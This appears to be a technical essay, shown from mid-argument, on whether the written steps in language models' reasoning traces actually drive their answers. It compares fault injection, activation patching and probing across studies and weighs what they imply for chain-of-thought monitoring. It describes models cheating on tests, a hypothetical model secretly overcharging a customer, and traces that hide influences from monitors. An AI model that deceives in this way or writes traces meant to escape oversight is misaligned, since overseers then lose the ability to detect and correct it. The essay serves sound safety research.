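Claude has a higher share of necessary steps than DeepSeek but only about half as many of them. On medical questions, DeepSeek's share is more than twice Claude's, and its count is about seven times as high. These counts are approximate because they multiply share by trace length, and a model's share may differ between its long and short traces.

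The study's main contrast still holds. On GSM8K, the share of necessary steps for OpenAI's o4-mini was 87.5%. The researchers left out traces with fewer than two steps, so o4-mini must have averaged at least 1.75 necessary steps per trace, more than every model in the table except MiniMax. The study doesn't list o4-mini's trace length, which is needed to tell whether it also averaged more than MiniMax.

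One of the study's weaker conclusions is that more verbose models are not more faithful. The researchers cite DeepSeek's long traces and low shares. But sentences that don't affect the answer automatically lower the share, so a wordier model would look less faithful even if it relied on just as many steps.

They also asked DeepSeek to explain why each of its steps was necessary. The traces grew from 12.3 to 17.6 steps, while the share of necessary steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. They concluded that the model wrote about the importance of its steps without making them important. But the number of necessary steps per trace rose from about 1.7 to 2.7. Some of that increase may be chance, because the test used only 100 examples, but the result hardly shows that the prompt had no effect.

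Trace length could also explain why Zhao and colleagues found that nearly 60% of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. The whole gap would be accounted for if Qwen's traces were 1.75 times as long as Nemotron's. For example, if Qwen's traces had 70 steps and Nemotron's had 40, both would have about 28 steps above the threshold.

Comparing methods on the same traces avoids this problem, as Nikankin and colleagues did when they compared ways of ranking steps for removal. Their percentages still can't be compared with those of other studies, because they are shares of a shortened trace that ends once the model can reach the answer. If that point comes after 40 of 100 steps, ten important steps are 25% of the shortened trace but 10% of the full one.

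Dilution also can't explain Jia and Mu's finding that faults did more harm when more steps remained, because padding would make a random fault in a long trace less harmful.

*Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* reports a measure that is less sensitive to padding, the top three steps' share of the total necessity score. Adding a step that scores exactly 0 doesn't change this share, but noise in the scores restores some of the sensitivity to padding. If three steps score 0.3 each and 37 idle ones score 0.01 each by chance, the top three account for 71% of the total. With 77 idle steps, they account for 54%.

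### Do counts solve the problem?

For radiation, they do. Let *w* be the number of points in the fault space, *F* the number that cause a failure, and *g* the tiny probability that radiation flips one particular bit in one particular cycle. A larger program is more likely to be hit, so the probability of a fault is about *gw*. The probability that this fault causes a failure is *F*/*w*. Multiplying them gives

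P(failure) ≈ *gw* × *F*/*w* = *gF*.

The size of the fault space cancels out, so the program with fewer harmful points is safer. When engineers test only a sample, they first have to scale the number of failures up to the whole space, using *w* × (failures in the sample)/(sample size), where *w* is the size of the fault space. In the 40-step trace, the estimate would be 40 × 5/20 = 10 load-bearing steps.

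Text has no equivalent of *g*. A model makes some mistakes often and others almost never, so each step *i* needs its own error probability *pᵢ* and its own effect *eᵢ*, the probability that a mistake there makes the answer wrong. For rare mistakes,

P(wrong answer caused by a mistake in a step) ≈ Σ *pᵢeᵢ*.

An idle step has an effect of 0, so it adds nothing to this sum, however often the model gets it wrong. Counts therefore remove the dilution, but they don't show which trace is more likely to go wrong. If a trace has ten load-bearing steps and the model gets each one wrong once in 1,000 attempts, the risk is about 1%. With five such steps, each wrong once in 100 attempts, it rises to about 5%.

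Arlat and Moraes, in *Collecting, Analyzing and Archiving Results from Fault Injection Experiments*, give an example of how much the rates of real faults can affect coverage. An engineer injects 150 faults into each of three modules, and the system detects 100, 110 and 140 of them. Pooling the results gives a detection coverage of 350/450 = 78%. But 80% of real faults occur in the first module, 15% in the second and 5% in the third. Weighted by those rates, coverage is 69%. The engineer can make this correction only because she has the results for each module.

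A study of traces could likewise publish separate results for each kind of step, such as calculations, copied numbers and plans. Anyone who later measured how often a model makes each kind of mistake could reweight the results to match. For faults in tool results, the weights should reflect how often the tool makes each kind of error. Attacks have no natural rate, because an attacker who can change one line will try to change the most damaging one. For attacks, the largest effect in the trace therefore matters more than the share or number of load-bearing steps.

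Counts also depend on where the experimenter divides the text. If each load-bearing line contains two sentences, counting sentences instead of lines could turn ten load-bearing steps into 20. Hardware experiments have a milder version of this problem. *Towards a Fault-Injection Benchmarking Suite* (2024) points out that the same program can have a very different fault space when engineers build it with a different runtime, the supporting code it needs to run.

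### Should faults that never became active count?

Idle instructions raise coverage because faults in them can't do harm, so one remedy is to leave those faults out. Barbosa and colleagues, whom Schirmeier and colleagues cite, argue that faults the program never activates don't belong in the calculation. In the two-letter program, excluding those faults would leave only the 48 harmful points, so coverage would be 0% with or without the idle instructions.

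Schirmeier and colleagues respond by replacing the idle instructions with ones that read the two memory locations before the program stores the letters there, and discard the values. Faults there now count as activated but still do no harm, so coverage rises again. The researchers also object that "activated" is too vague for a fair comparison. Engineers may rule out only faults in unused memory, or also those the program will overwrite, or even those that later arithmetic will cancel, depending on how thorough their analysis is.

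Leaving out dormant faults is reasonable for other purposes. *ProFIPy* (2020) describes a tool that saves time by first running a program without faults and dropping every injection point the workload doesn't reach. Arlat and colleagues left dormant faults out of the Delta-4 results to judge how well the system handled active ones. Schirmeier and colleagues' objection applies to using the resulting percentage to compare two different programs.

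In a trace, the experimenter can't directly observe whether a fault was activated. Leaving out every step whose alteration had no effect would be circular, because all the remaining steps would be load-bearing by construction. Leaving out steps based on their wording is unreliable. If the experimenter ignores sentences without numbers, "Let me think about this carefully" no longer dilutes the result, but "So that's 12 pens at 3 pounds each" still does, even if the model has already written it five times. Counting load-bearing steps avoids the need to decide which steps to leave out, because a dormant fault and a harmless active one both add 0.

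### What can an experimenter conclude from zero changes?

An altered step may leave the answer unchanged for many reasons, but there is also a statistical limit on what such a result can show. If a fault changes the answer with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no changes in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

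For 100 runs, the bound is 2.95%. A quick approximation is 3/*n*.

| Runs, with no changed answers | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

Jia and Mu used this kind of bound for their steering experiment, where 0 changes in 726 runs put the rate below 0.41%. A two-sided interval is slightly wider, with an upper end of about 3.6% for 100 runs, so a study should state which it uses.

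The bound's meaning depends on how the experimenter spread the runs across steps. A hundred runs of one altered step limit the effect of that fault in that step. One run on each of 100 randomly chosen steps limits only the average effect, so nearly 3% of steps could still change the answer every time. In traces of 144 sentences, that would be about four sentences per trace. If the model always takes its most probable continuation, repeating one altered step 100 times should give the same result each time. The 100 runs then count as one, and the upper bound is 95%.

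Testing many steps weakens the conclusion further. If an experimenter runs each of 144 altered sentences 100 times and never sees a change, the 3% bound holds for any one sentence chosen in advance. To be 95% confident about all of them together, the experimenter must raise the bound to 7.7%.

In most experiments, some answers also change in the control. If 97 of 100 runs end in 30 both with and without the pens fault, the estimated effect is 0, with a 95% margin of nearly 5 percentage points either way. The 3% bound doesn't apply because the experimenter is estimating the difference between two uncertain rates.

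### What a study should report

To make figures from different studies comparable, researchers need to publish more than a percentage:

- **Models and questions.** Include the settings and the number of traces discarded. Jia and Mu, for example, started with 11,390 questions and kept 7,691 correct traces with several steps.
- **Steps.** Give the rule for splitting the text, any sentences the rule ignores, and the spread of trace lengths as well as the average.
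- **Faults.** Describe the kind and size of each change, who or what wrote it, and what the model saw afterwards. *ZOFI* (2019), which presents a tool for injecting faults into processor registers, reports coverage separately for five choices of target registers.
- **Sites.** State how many sites were eligible, how many the experimenter tested, how the experimenter chose them, and any weights used after grouping.
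- **Raw results.** Publish *F* and *N* for the altered runs and the controls, with separate figures for each kind of step and fault.
- **Load-bearing steps.** Give the threshold, the number per trace and the share, and say whether the denominator is the full trace or a shortened one.
- **Uncertainty.** Allow for the fact that runs from the same trace tend to agree, and give an upper bound wherever no answers changed.
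- **Exclusions.** Count the runs left out and explain why, including empty continuations, unreadable answers and faults judged inactive.
- **Individual runs.** Keep each fault linked to its outcome. Arlat and Moraes recommend a relational database for this, because separate spreadsheets for inputs and results can make it hard to trace a surprising outcome back to its cause.

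## Does editing the text show what the model's internal computation used?

An experimenter who changes 36 to 46 in a trace observes only the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out. Hardware engineers face a similar limit when they inject faults through software. The method is fast, but it can alter only the parts of a machine that a program can address, while radiation can cause faults anywhere in the chip.

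This limit can change the result. In *Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack*, Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos flipped bits in the registers and memory used by ten programs, and separately in a simulated processor's physical storage, such as its caches. For 13 of the 45 pairs of programs, the two methods gave opposite answers about which program was more vulnerable. They then protected one program by duplicating and encoding its calculations. Faults in its registers and memory did 3.8 times less damage, but its vulnerability in the simulated processor rose by 30%, mainly because it crashed more often. Software-level injection also can't imitate a fault that corrupts finished output waiting in a cache, because the program never handles that data again.

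Schirmeier and Breddemann reached a more favourable result in *Quantitative Cross-Layer Evaluation of Transient-Fault Injection Techniques for Algorithm Comparison*, which compared faults in the registers of a small processor without caches with faults in its logic gates. When they ranked 18 programs by coverage, the two kinds of fault put 18 of the 153 pairs in opposite orders. Only three pairs were in opposite orders when they ranked the programs by estimated number of failures. Agreement between levels also depends on the kind of failure. Wei, Thomas and colleagues found in *Quantifying the Accuracy of High-Level Fault Injection Techniques for Hardware Faults* that faults in a compiler's intermediate code and in machine code produced nearly the same share of silent wrong outputs, but shares of crashes that differed by as much as 40%.

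Researchers can easily edit a language model's written reasoning, but to test the underlying computation, they have to change the model's internal numbers.

### How activation patching works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After every layer the token has a long list of numbers, its activations, and later tokens can draw on these. This is how a second step can make use of the 36 in the first. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. For the pens question, it would work like this:

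1. Run the model on a trace that says "12 x 3 = 46", and save the activations of the 46 after one layer, such as layer 8.
2. Run the model on the original trace. When the calculation reaches layer 8, overwrite the activations of the 36 with the saved ones.
3. Let the model continue, and record its answer.

The text still contains 36, but from layer 8 upwards the later tokens use the activations of a 46. If the model answers 40, the information in those activations reached the answer. An experimenter can repeat this at different layers to estimate where the later tokens pick up the information. Anthropic used the same general kind of intervention when it replaced Texas with California inside Claude.

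### The same steps, patched and edited

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) applied both methods to the same traces. Their questions are chains of lookups among made-up names. Suppose the prompt says that Dax's teacher is Wug and that Wug's neighbour is Blick. Asked for the neighbour of Dax's teacher, the model writes "Step 1: Wug" and "Step 2: Blick", and answers Blick. In an altered prompt, Dax's teacher is Fep. Both prompts say that Fep's neighbour is Toma, so copying the activations of Fep onto Wug should change the answer to Toma.

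Every patch therefore has a predicted answer, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane counted a step as load-bearing only if the model gave that answer after they patched the step. They wrote 250 questions, 50 for each length from two to six lookups, or "hops". They kept the runs in which the model answered correctly and in the required format, then patched each step in turn.

At layer 8, Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer after 76.9% of 851 patches. At layer 4 the figure was 78.3%, and by layer 20 of 36 the effect had disappeared, probably because the later text had already taken what it needed from lower layers. Four controls help to interpret these figures:

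- **Random position.** They put the same activations into a randomly chosen stretch of text outside the steps. The model gave the predicted answer 11.3% of the time.
- **Original fact.** They patched the name in the prompt's own statement of the fact, then had the model write the whole trace. This produced the predicted answer 83% of the time.
- **After the answer.** Patches made once the model had answered never changed the answer.
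- **Foreign name.** They patched in a name from another question that didn't appear in the prompt. The model answered with that name in 1 to 15% of runs.

To edit the text, the researchers replaced the name in the written step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Qwen3-4B then gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of 873 cases. Of the 851 cases tested both ways, 111 changed only after the text edit and 14 only after the patch, a difference of 97 cases, or 11.4 percentage points.

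| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Usable runs | 224 of 250 | 120 of 250 |
| Predicted answer after text edit | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Predicted answer after patch | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Gap on matched cases | 11.4 points | 9.9 points |
| Patch, questions with 2 hops | 75–79% | 68.4% |
| Patch, questions with 6 hops | 75–79% | 29.7% |

For the larger model, the gap shrank from 20.2 points at two hops to 6.6 at six. Its patching rate stayed between 75 and 79% at every length, so the gap must have shrunk mostly because the text-editing rate fell.

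Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane interpret the fall in the smaller model's patching rate, from 68% to 30%, as a sign that its written steps become mere narration on longer problems. But its text-editing rate was only 9 to 19 points higher at every length, so that rate must also have fallen, from at least 77% to at most 49%. With either method, the model reaches the predicted answer only if it also gets all the remaining lookups right, and this model produced a usable run on fewer than half of the questions. It may often have followed the altered name and then got a later lookup wrong. A fairer test would keep only the cases in which the model reaches the predicted answer when it reads the altered prompt normally.

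### Does editing overstate, or does patching understate?

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the stated steps. This could happen if the model normally carries the name forward in the activations of other tokens and hardly uses the written step. The model might then attend to a contradictory name in the text more than it did to the original.

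Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's control suggests that patching understates the dependence. The names are invented, so the model can learn the facts only from the prompt, and apart from lucky guesses every correct answer depends on them. But patching a fact in the prompt gave the predicted answer 83% of the time. If the method misses about a sixth of the cases where the dependence is almost certain, a failed patch on a written step is weak evidence that the model didn't use the step. The 83% is a practical ceiling for patching, and the text-editing rate of 88.2% is above it. The patching rate of 76.9% is 93% of that ceiling, slightly less than the 96% they report.

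A patch can miss in several ways. If two names have different numbers of tokens, the patch covers only part of the span, and some of the original name can remain. The layers below the patch still carry the full original name. In up to 19% of patched runs, the answer changed to something other than the prediction, and those runs count as failures even though the patch had an effect.

Replacing the model's entire representation at a name's position before the first layer amounts to editing the text. The gap between the two methods should therefore close as the patch moves to earlier layers, but moving it from layer 8 to layer 4 narrowed the gap by only 1.4 points. Repeating the comparison with names of equal token length would show how much of the remaining gap comes from incomplete patches.

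Until someone does that, the gap shows that the two methods disagree, but not which of them is wrong. They also test different things. The text edit directly tests what the model would have done if the step had said something else. The patch tests whether the activations at that step, from a given layer upwards, carry the step's content to the answer.

### When the model notices the change

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it added pairs of three-digit numbers in stages. A trace might contain "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". The researchers changed one digit, such as the first digit of the second 511, and checked whether the next number the model wrote followed from the altered one.

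The model did so 39.3% of the time on average. Even at the end, where it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original. When allowed to continue freely, the model openly corrected the mistake in 73.3% of 60 hand-labelled runs and carried it through to its answer in 3.3%.

They then patched the activations for the second addition at one layer after another. When they patched layers 5 to 19, the model mostly followed the altered number. With patches in earlier or later layers, it mostly kept the original result. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers check the text for inconsistencies, so the model can detect a text edit, which is present from the start, and draw on other tokens instead. A patch in the middle layers would come after this check.

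To test this, they recorded the model's attention patterns while it solved unaltered problems, then imposed those patterns on runs with an altered digit. The model relied more on the altered number, as they had predicted. As a control, they also imposed patterns recorded from altered runs, since freezing attention might itself have an effect.

This leads to a general objection to fault injection. A model may use the 511 in an ordinary run but switch to another route when the 511 looks wrong. The experiment then measures the route that the fault provoked. Backup components in engineered systems also take over when a part fails, but here a single wrong digit is enough to trigger the switch. The objection mainly weakens conclusions drawn from unchanged answers. Freezing the attention pattern is only a partial remedy, since it puts the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

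The two studies' results probably differ because one kind of fault is easier to detect. A model can detect the error in 111 + 400 = 611 by doing the sum, but it has to go back to the prompt to detect that "Fep" is wrong. If so, text editing will show less dependence than patching where the model can easily check the step, and may show more where it can't. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's advice to treat text-editing scores as upper bounds would then hold for their lookups but not for easy arithmetic.

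### Reading activations without changing them

Observing the model before intervening is one way to avoid the objection. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models small systems of equations, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". They trained a separate probe for each token position and layer to predict the value of each variable from the activations there. If the model had worked out A before it began its trace, a probe at the question's tokens should be able to predict A's value.

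For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe on the question predicted A correctly 17.9% of the time and B 50.5% of the time in problems of this form. During the trace, accuracy rose above 97% for both, usually a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. Eight other models showed the same pattern. When a problem included an equation that the answer didn't require, the probes never reliably predicted that equation's value.

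Kudo and colleagues then patched activations from one problem into another. Patches in the trace could change the final answer, but patches in the question could not once the trace had been written. Later parts of the trace had the most influence. They conclude that the models compute their answers as they write.

That conclusion is well supported for these problems, although the model seems to have had partial information about B before it wrote anything. The probes chose among ten digits, so their 50% accuracy for B is far above chance. The researchers also designed the problems to require a trace and showed the models three worked examples in the exact format. Kang and colleagues instead chose sums that their model might manage without a trace, and a second route is most likely to exist for such problems.

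### Does dependence rise with difficulty?

Jia and Mu found that altered steps led to wrong answers more often on tasks that were harder for the model. Qwen3-4B showed no such trend as the number of hops increased, and Qwen3-1.7B showed the reverse.

These results may be compatible, because "harder" means different things in the two studies. A chain of six lookups is longer than a chain of two, but each lookup is just as easy and the facts are still in the prompt. Jia and Mu's hardest task contained calculations that the model would have had trouble redoing.

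The studies also count outcomes differently. Jia and Mu counted any wrong answer after a fault, while Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane counted only the wrong answer predicted from the fault. Suppose a model follows the altered step in 80% of runs and gets each remaining lookup right 90% of the time. It reaches the predicted answer in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of runs if one lookup remains, and in 0.8 × 0.9⁵ = 47% if five remain. By Jia and Mu's count, at least 80% of runs would go wrong in both cases. Only Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's count would therefore make the model appear to depend less on the altered step when more lookups remain, even though it follows that step equally often.

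*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence. The study edits text, although Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane list it among those that patch activations. The researchers chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns a written structure into a decision, so every edit to the structure implies one correct new decision. For example, the items on a marking scheme add up to a grade. They tested 12 models on four tasks and compared how often a model's decision matched its own structure with how often its decisions matched the structure both before and after the edit. On three of the tasks, the second rate was lower by 18 to 23 percentage points on average.

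The drop was larger when the model had another way to reach the decision. In the grading task, the model needs the marking scheme, and the strongest models had drops of only about 6 to 13 points. In another task, the model traced a short program line by line and then predicted its output. The program stayed in the prompt, so a capable model could work through it again and ignore the edited trace. Within the Qwen3 family, the drop was 13 points for the smallest model and 58 for the largest, whose output matched its own trace 74% of the time but an edited trace only 17% of the time.

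Somov and colleagues then had models send the structure to an external tool, which applied the rule and returned the decision. The drop shrank to less than 3 points in most cases. They infer that much of the original drop came from difficulty applying the rule. For program tracing, they instead conclude that capable models had been bypassing the trace. This second explanation fits the data better, because the models best able to apply the rule had the largest drops. The tool also makes the task much easier, since the model only has to copy the edited structure into a request.

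A direct test would vary how hard the altered step is to redo separately from how many steps follow it. It would edit and patch the same steps, and count predicted answers separately from other wrong ones. If dependence rose with the difficulty of redoing a step but not with the length of the chain, Jia and Mu's result and the lookup results would both hold.

### Internal scores that are hard to interpret

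A method that looks inside the model isn't automatically closer to the truth. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, replaced the activations of a whole trace with activations from a run without one, and measured how far the log probability of the answer fell. They did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the trace. With *d* for the drop from the trace and *c* for the drop from the other tokens, their score at each layer is essentially

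(*d* − *c*) / (*d* + *c*),

or 0 if *c* is larger. A drop of 0.6 from the trace and 0.2 from the other tokens would give a score of 0.5.

Qwen3-4B, which gave the predicted answer after 76.9% of Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's patches, scored 0 at every layer on 20 general-knowledge questions. The contrast is less surprising because the model hadn't written the trace, which consisted of supporting material from the dataset and the phrase "Let's think step by step". In a second test, on common misconceptions, the trace was only that phrase, so scores near 0 were to be expected. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also warn that a model can read the trace in lower layers and move the information to other tokens, in which case patching the trace in higher layers has no effect.

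They report that scores tended to be higher on school word problems that took the model more computation, which would support Jia and Mu. But their published results for DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model, provide little evidence for this. Across the 20 problems, the correlation between the score and how improbable the correct answer was without a trace is only about 0.13.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, patched smaller units called "features". They found these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Copying 20 features from a prompt with worked examples into a prompt without them raised the probability of the correct answer in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but not reliably in one with 70 million. Randomly chosen features often worked better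 than those that differed most between the two prompts. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is widely spread. But they took the features from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether a model uses its own steps.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, patched the activations of one token from a trace into a run in which the model had to answer a school word problem immediately. Without a patch, Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems when it answered immediately and 84.6% with a trace. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the correct answer, often even when the trace had ended in a wrong one.

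The 99.5% overstates how reliably patching works, because it requires only one success per problem, and a trace of about 180 tokens and 16 layers allows nearly 3,000 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 500 chance of success, at least one would succeed on 99.7% of problems. The average success rate, 18 to 33% depending on the layer, is more informative. The content of the patches did matter, since only 20.7% of the successful ones still worked after the researchers replaced them with random numbers of the same overall size.

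It is less clear what the successful patches carried. Patches from verbs worked 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for patches from the numbers that went into calculations. Patches from the first quarter of the trace worked better than those from the last quarter, where most of the results should be. After many successful patches, the model wrote out its reasoning despite the instruction to answer directly. Some patches may therefore have triggered a new trace instead of supplying the solution from the old one.

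In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) ran a follow-up on 25 tasks. They computed a direction by averaging the activations that had led to correct answers and subtracting part of the average of those that hadn't. They then turned the model's activations toward that direction once, just before it answered. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it wrote a full trace. But they built a separate direction for each question, using patches they had already checked against the correct answer. When they averaged the directions for a whole task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

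## What can someone monitoring a reasoning trace conclude from these tests?

A monitor reads reasoning traces to detect errors or misconduct, such as cheating on a test or preparing to send money without permission. Fault injection shows whether an answer depends on a step, which is usually not what the monitor needs to know.

### The case for reading traces

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for monitoring reasoning traces. It describes an automated monitor that flags suspicious traces so that a developer can block, replace or examine the response. Models that misbehave in tests have often written down what they were doing, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

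Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, hard tasks force a model to write. While a model calculates its next token, information moves only upwards through its layers. A result from a high layer can return to a low one only if the model writes it down and reads it back, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the trace. Second, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, though training could remove this tendency.

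Under the first reason, monitoring protects against a dangerous action only if the action requires extended reasoning, the words keep their ordinary meaning, and the incriminating part of the reasoning appears in the text. Korbak and colleagues accept that none of these is guaranteed. They add that traces could become less useful with more reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results), rewards for traces that look acceptable, or new designs that reason without text. They therefore recommend monitoring only alongside other safety measures. They also suggest altering traces as one way to evaluate them, since a low rate of changed answers could mean that the answers depend little on the written reasoning.

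### Does a step have to affect the answer to be useful?

Jia and Mu hold that reading a reasoning trace is informative only if the trace causally influences the output. Their argument seems to be that the purpose of monitoring is to find out what produced the answer, and a decorative step had no part in producing it.

A sentence can reveal a model's intention without causing its answer, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Suppose a model working for the pen shop writes "The customer won't notice if I leave out the discount" and charges 36 pounds. If an experimenter deletes that sentence, the model may still charge 36 every time, because whatever led it to overcharge is still there. The sentence would then be decorative, even though it is the most useful line in the trace for a monitor.

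Suppose the model overcharges deliberately in 1% of runs, and writes such a sentence in 60% of those runs and 0.1% of the others. When the sentence appears, the probability of deliberate overcharging is

(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 86%.

The calculation is the same whether or not the sentence influences the bill.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Under this definition, the trace doesn't have to reflect the model's internal reasoning. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips "2 x 2 = 4" during a long multiplication. The trace is incomplete, but any monitor that can supply the missing product can still follow it.

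A trace can also be uninformative even when the answer depends on it. A monitor checking the traces of Bürger and colleagues' diagnostic models for bias would have found almost nothing, although the models needed those traces to reach the diagnosis.

How much the written reasoning affects the answer matters most when the monitor finds nothing suspicious. A written plan to cheat is evidence of cheating even if it didn't affect the answer, but a trace without one is reassuring only if the model would have needed to write the plan down to carry it out. Korbak and colleagues similarly argue that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but can't provide strong evidence of safety.

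Two studies using Scruples suggest that when the steps in a trace have little effect on the answer, the trace can also be less useful to a monitor. Scruples is a collection of anecdotes for which a model judges whether the author was in the wrong. Du and colleagues used 100 anecdotes whose authors most readers had blamed, and sometimes added a cue suggesting that the author was not at fault. Qwen3-1.7B agreed with the suggested verdict 95% of the time with the cue and 37% without it. Only 15% of the traces written with the cue contained a consequential step, compared with 58% of those written without it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports very low monitorability on Scruples for the company's own models. The studies tested different models, so the connection is only suggestive, but if a cue settles the verdict in advance, the trace would have little effect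 on the answer and contain little that a monitor could use.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Jia and Mu infer a structural problem for monitoring from the rates at which Gemma bypassed or followed faults. On easy tasks the model ignores wrong steps, so flagging an error in the trace raises a false alarm, and a trace without errors may hide a shortcut. On hard tasks the model follows wrong steps, so a monitor has to act before the model commits to an answer. They conclude that monitoring is most needed on hard tasks, where there is the least time for it. They didn't run a monitor to test this.

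The claim about easy tasks holds only for using a wrong step to predict a wrong answer. Even there, planted faults probably exaggerate the problem. The models in Phan and colleagues' study seldom corrected wrong conclusions they had reached themselves. If this is typical, most of a model's own errors lead to a wrong answer, and an alarm about one would usually be correct. The claim doesn't hold for a monitor that looks for intentions, since a trace can reveal an intention even when the task is easy.

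How much time a monitor has to intervene on hard tasks depends on what happens after the trace. The operator of a chatbot can hold back the answer until the monitor has read the whole trace. In Jia and Mu's own data, planted faults also led to wrong answers most often when nine or more steps remained, which would give a monitor reading along the most time to react. Time is short mainly with agents, which are models that take actions such as running commands or sending payments. An agent may act between two stretches of reasoning, so the monitor has to read the trace before every action that can't be undone.

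Jia and Mu's underlying finding supports the case for monitoring. If answers depend more on the written steps when a task is hard for the model, traces should be most reliable for the demanding tasks that worry Korbak and colleagues. Du and colleagues found the same tendency without planting faults. Traces for AIME problems almost always contained a consequential step, while fewer traces for easier sets of problems did.

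### Text written after the answer has settled

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step, they used the model's activations to estimate the probability of the correct answer, and counted the model as committed once the estimate passed 30%. They also checked whether the text had stated the answer yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

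This concerns whether a model keeps writing after its answer is already recoverable, which *Drop the Act* (2026) calls temporal faithfulness. That is separate from whether the written premises support the answer and whether the steps caused it. Low agreement isn't necessarily a fault in the trace, because a well-ordered argument states its conclusion last, and a model that becomes confident halfway through will have an answer that its text doesn't state until the end. The 30% threshold is also so low that a completely undecided model would count as committed on a question with two possible answers.

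In 58% of the mismatches, the internal probability hardly changed during the step. Li and colleagues call these confabulated steps. Replacing their text left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. This is good evidence that much of the text doesn't affect the answer. Cutting the trace at a confabulated step also gave an accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step. This is weaker evidence, because confabulated steps are written after the answer has settled and so probably come later than average, and a later cut leaves the model more of its reasoning.

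For a monitor, the larger problem is that idle text looks like any other text. Three language models that saw only the traces labeled 82% of the cases they inspected as premature convergence, a different category. Some of these labels may be defensible because the categories overlap, but the judges in Du and colleagues' study were also poor at identifying the steps that mattered. A monitor shouldn't treat "Let me verify this" as evidence that the model verified anything.

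Li and colleagues also report that timing agreement tended to be lowest where writing a trace improved accuracy most, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and problem set. If this held generally, it would weaken the case for monitoring, because traces would be least informative where models need them most. However, the result depends heavily on one set of planning problems, and a rank correlation was not statistically significant. A trace that doesn't show when the answer formed may still show what the model was trying to do.

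### Does a trace have to name the hint?

Much of the evidence that traces are unfaithful comes from tests with hints. The experimenter adds a hint toward a wrong answer, keeps the runs in which the model switches to that answer, and counts a trace as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava dispute this method in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They tested three small models with three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, a label in the question's metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. For every combination of model and hint, at least 80% of the traces counted as unfaithful by this method.

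They argue that this confuses an incomplete trace with an unfaithful one. When they replaced the unfaithful traces with "...", the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. In those cases the model was using the trace even though the text left out the hint. They also report that a trace can carry part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. This agrees with Macar and colleagues' experiment, in which traces copied into a prompt without the hint still led the model toward the hinted answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that traces leave out the hint because their statements usually serve a purpose in reaching the answer, and mentioning the hint may not.

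Their other evidence comes from repeated sampling. If *n* traces for a question end in the hinted answer and *c* of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen traces mentions it is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* traces from *n*. For the professor's opinion, this reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16 in one model and stayed below 0.5 in the other two. For the metadata and the black squares, extra samples hardly helped.

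The high figure is less useful to a monitor than it sounds, because the monitor of a deployed model normally sees only the trace that led to the action. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 traces would mention it 89% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a trace can omit a hint without being false or useless, but the hint tests still show that a monitor can't rely on a trace to reveal that kind of influence.

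### Can the monitor ask the model?

A monitor could ask the model to explain its answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, using a method they call Thought Injection. They wrote 50 requests for five-item lists in which models almost always include a particular item, such as Einstein in a list of the greatest scientists of the 20th century.

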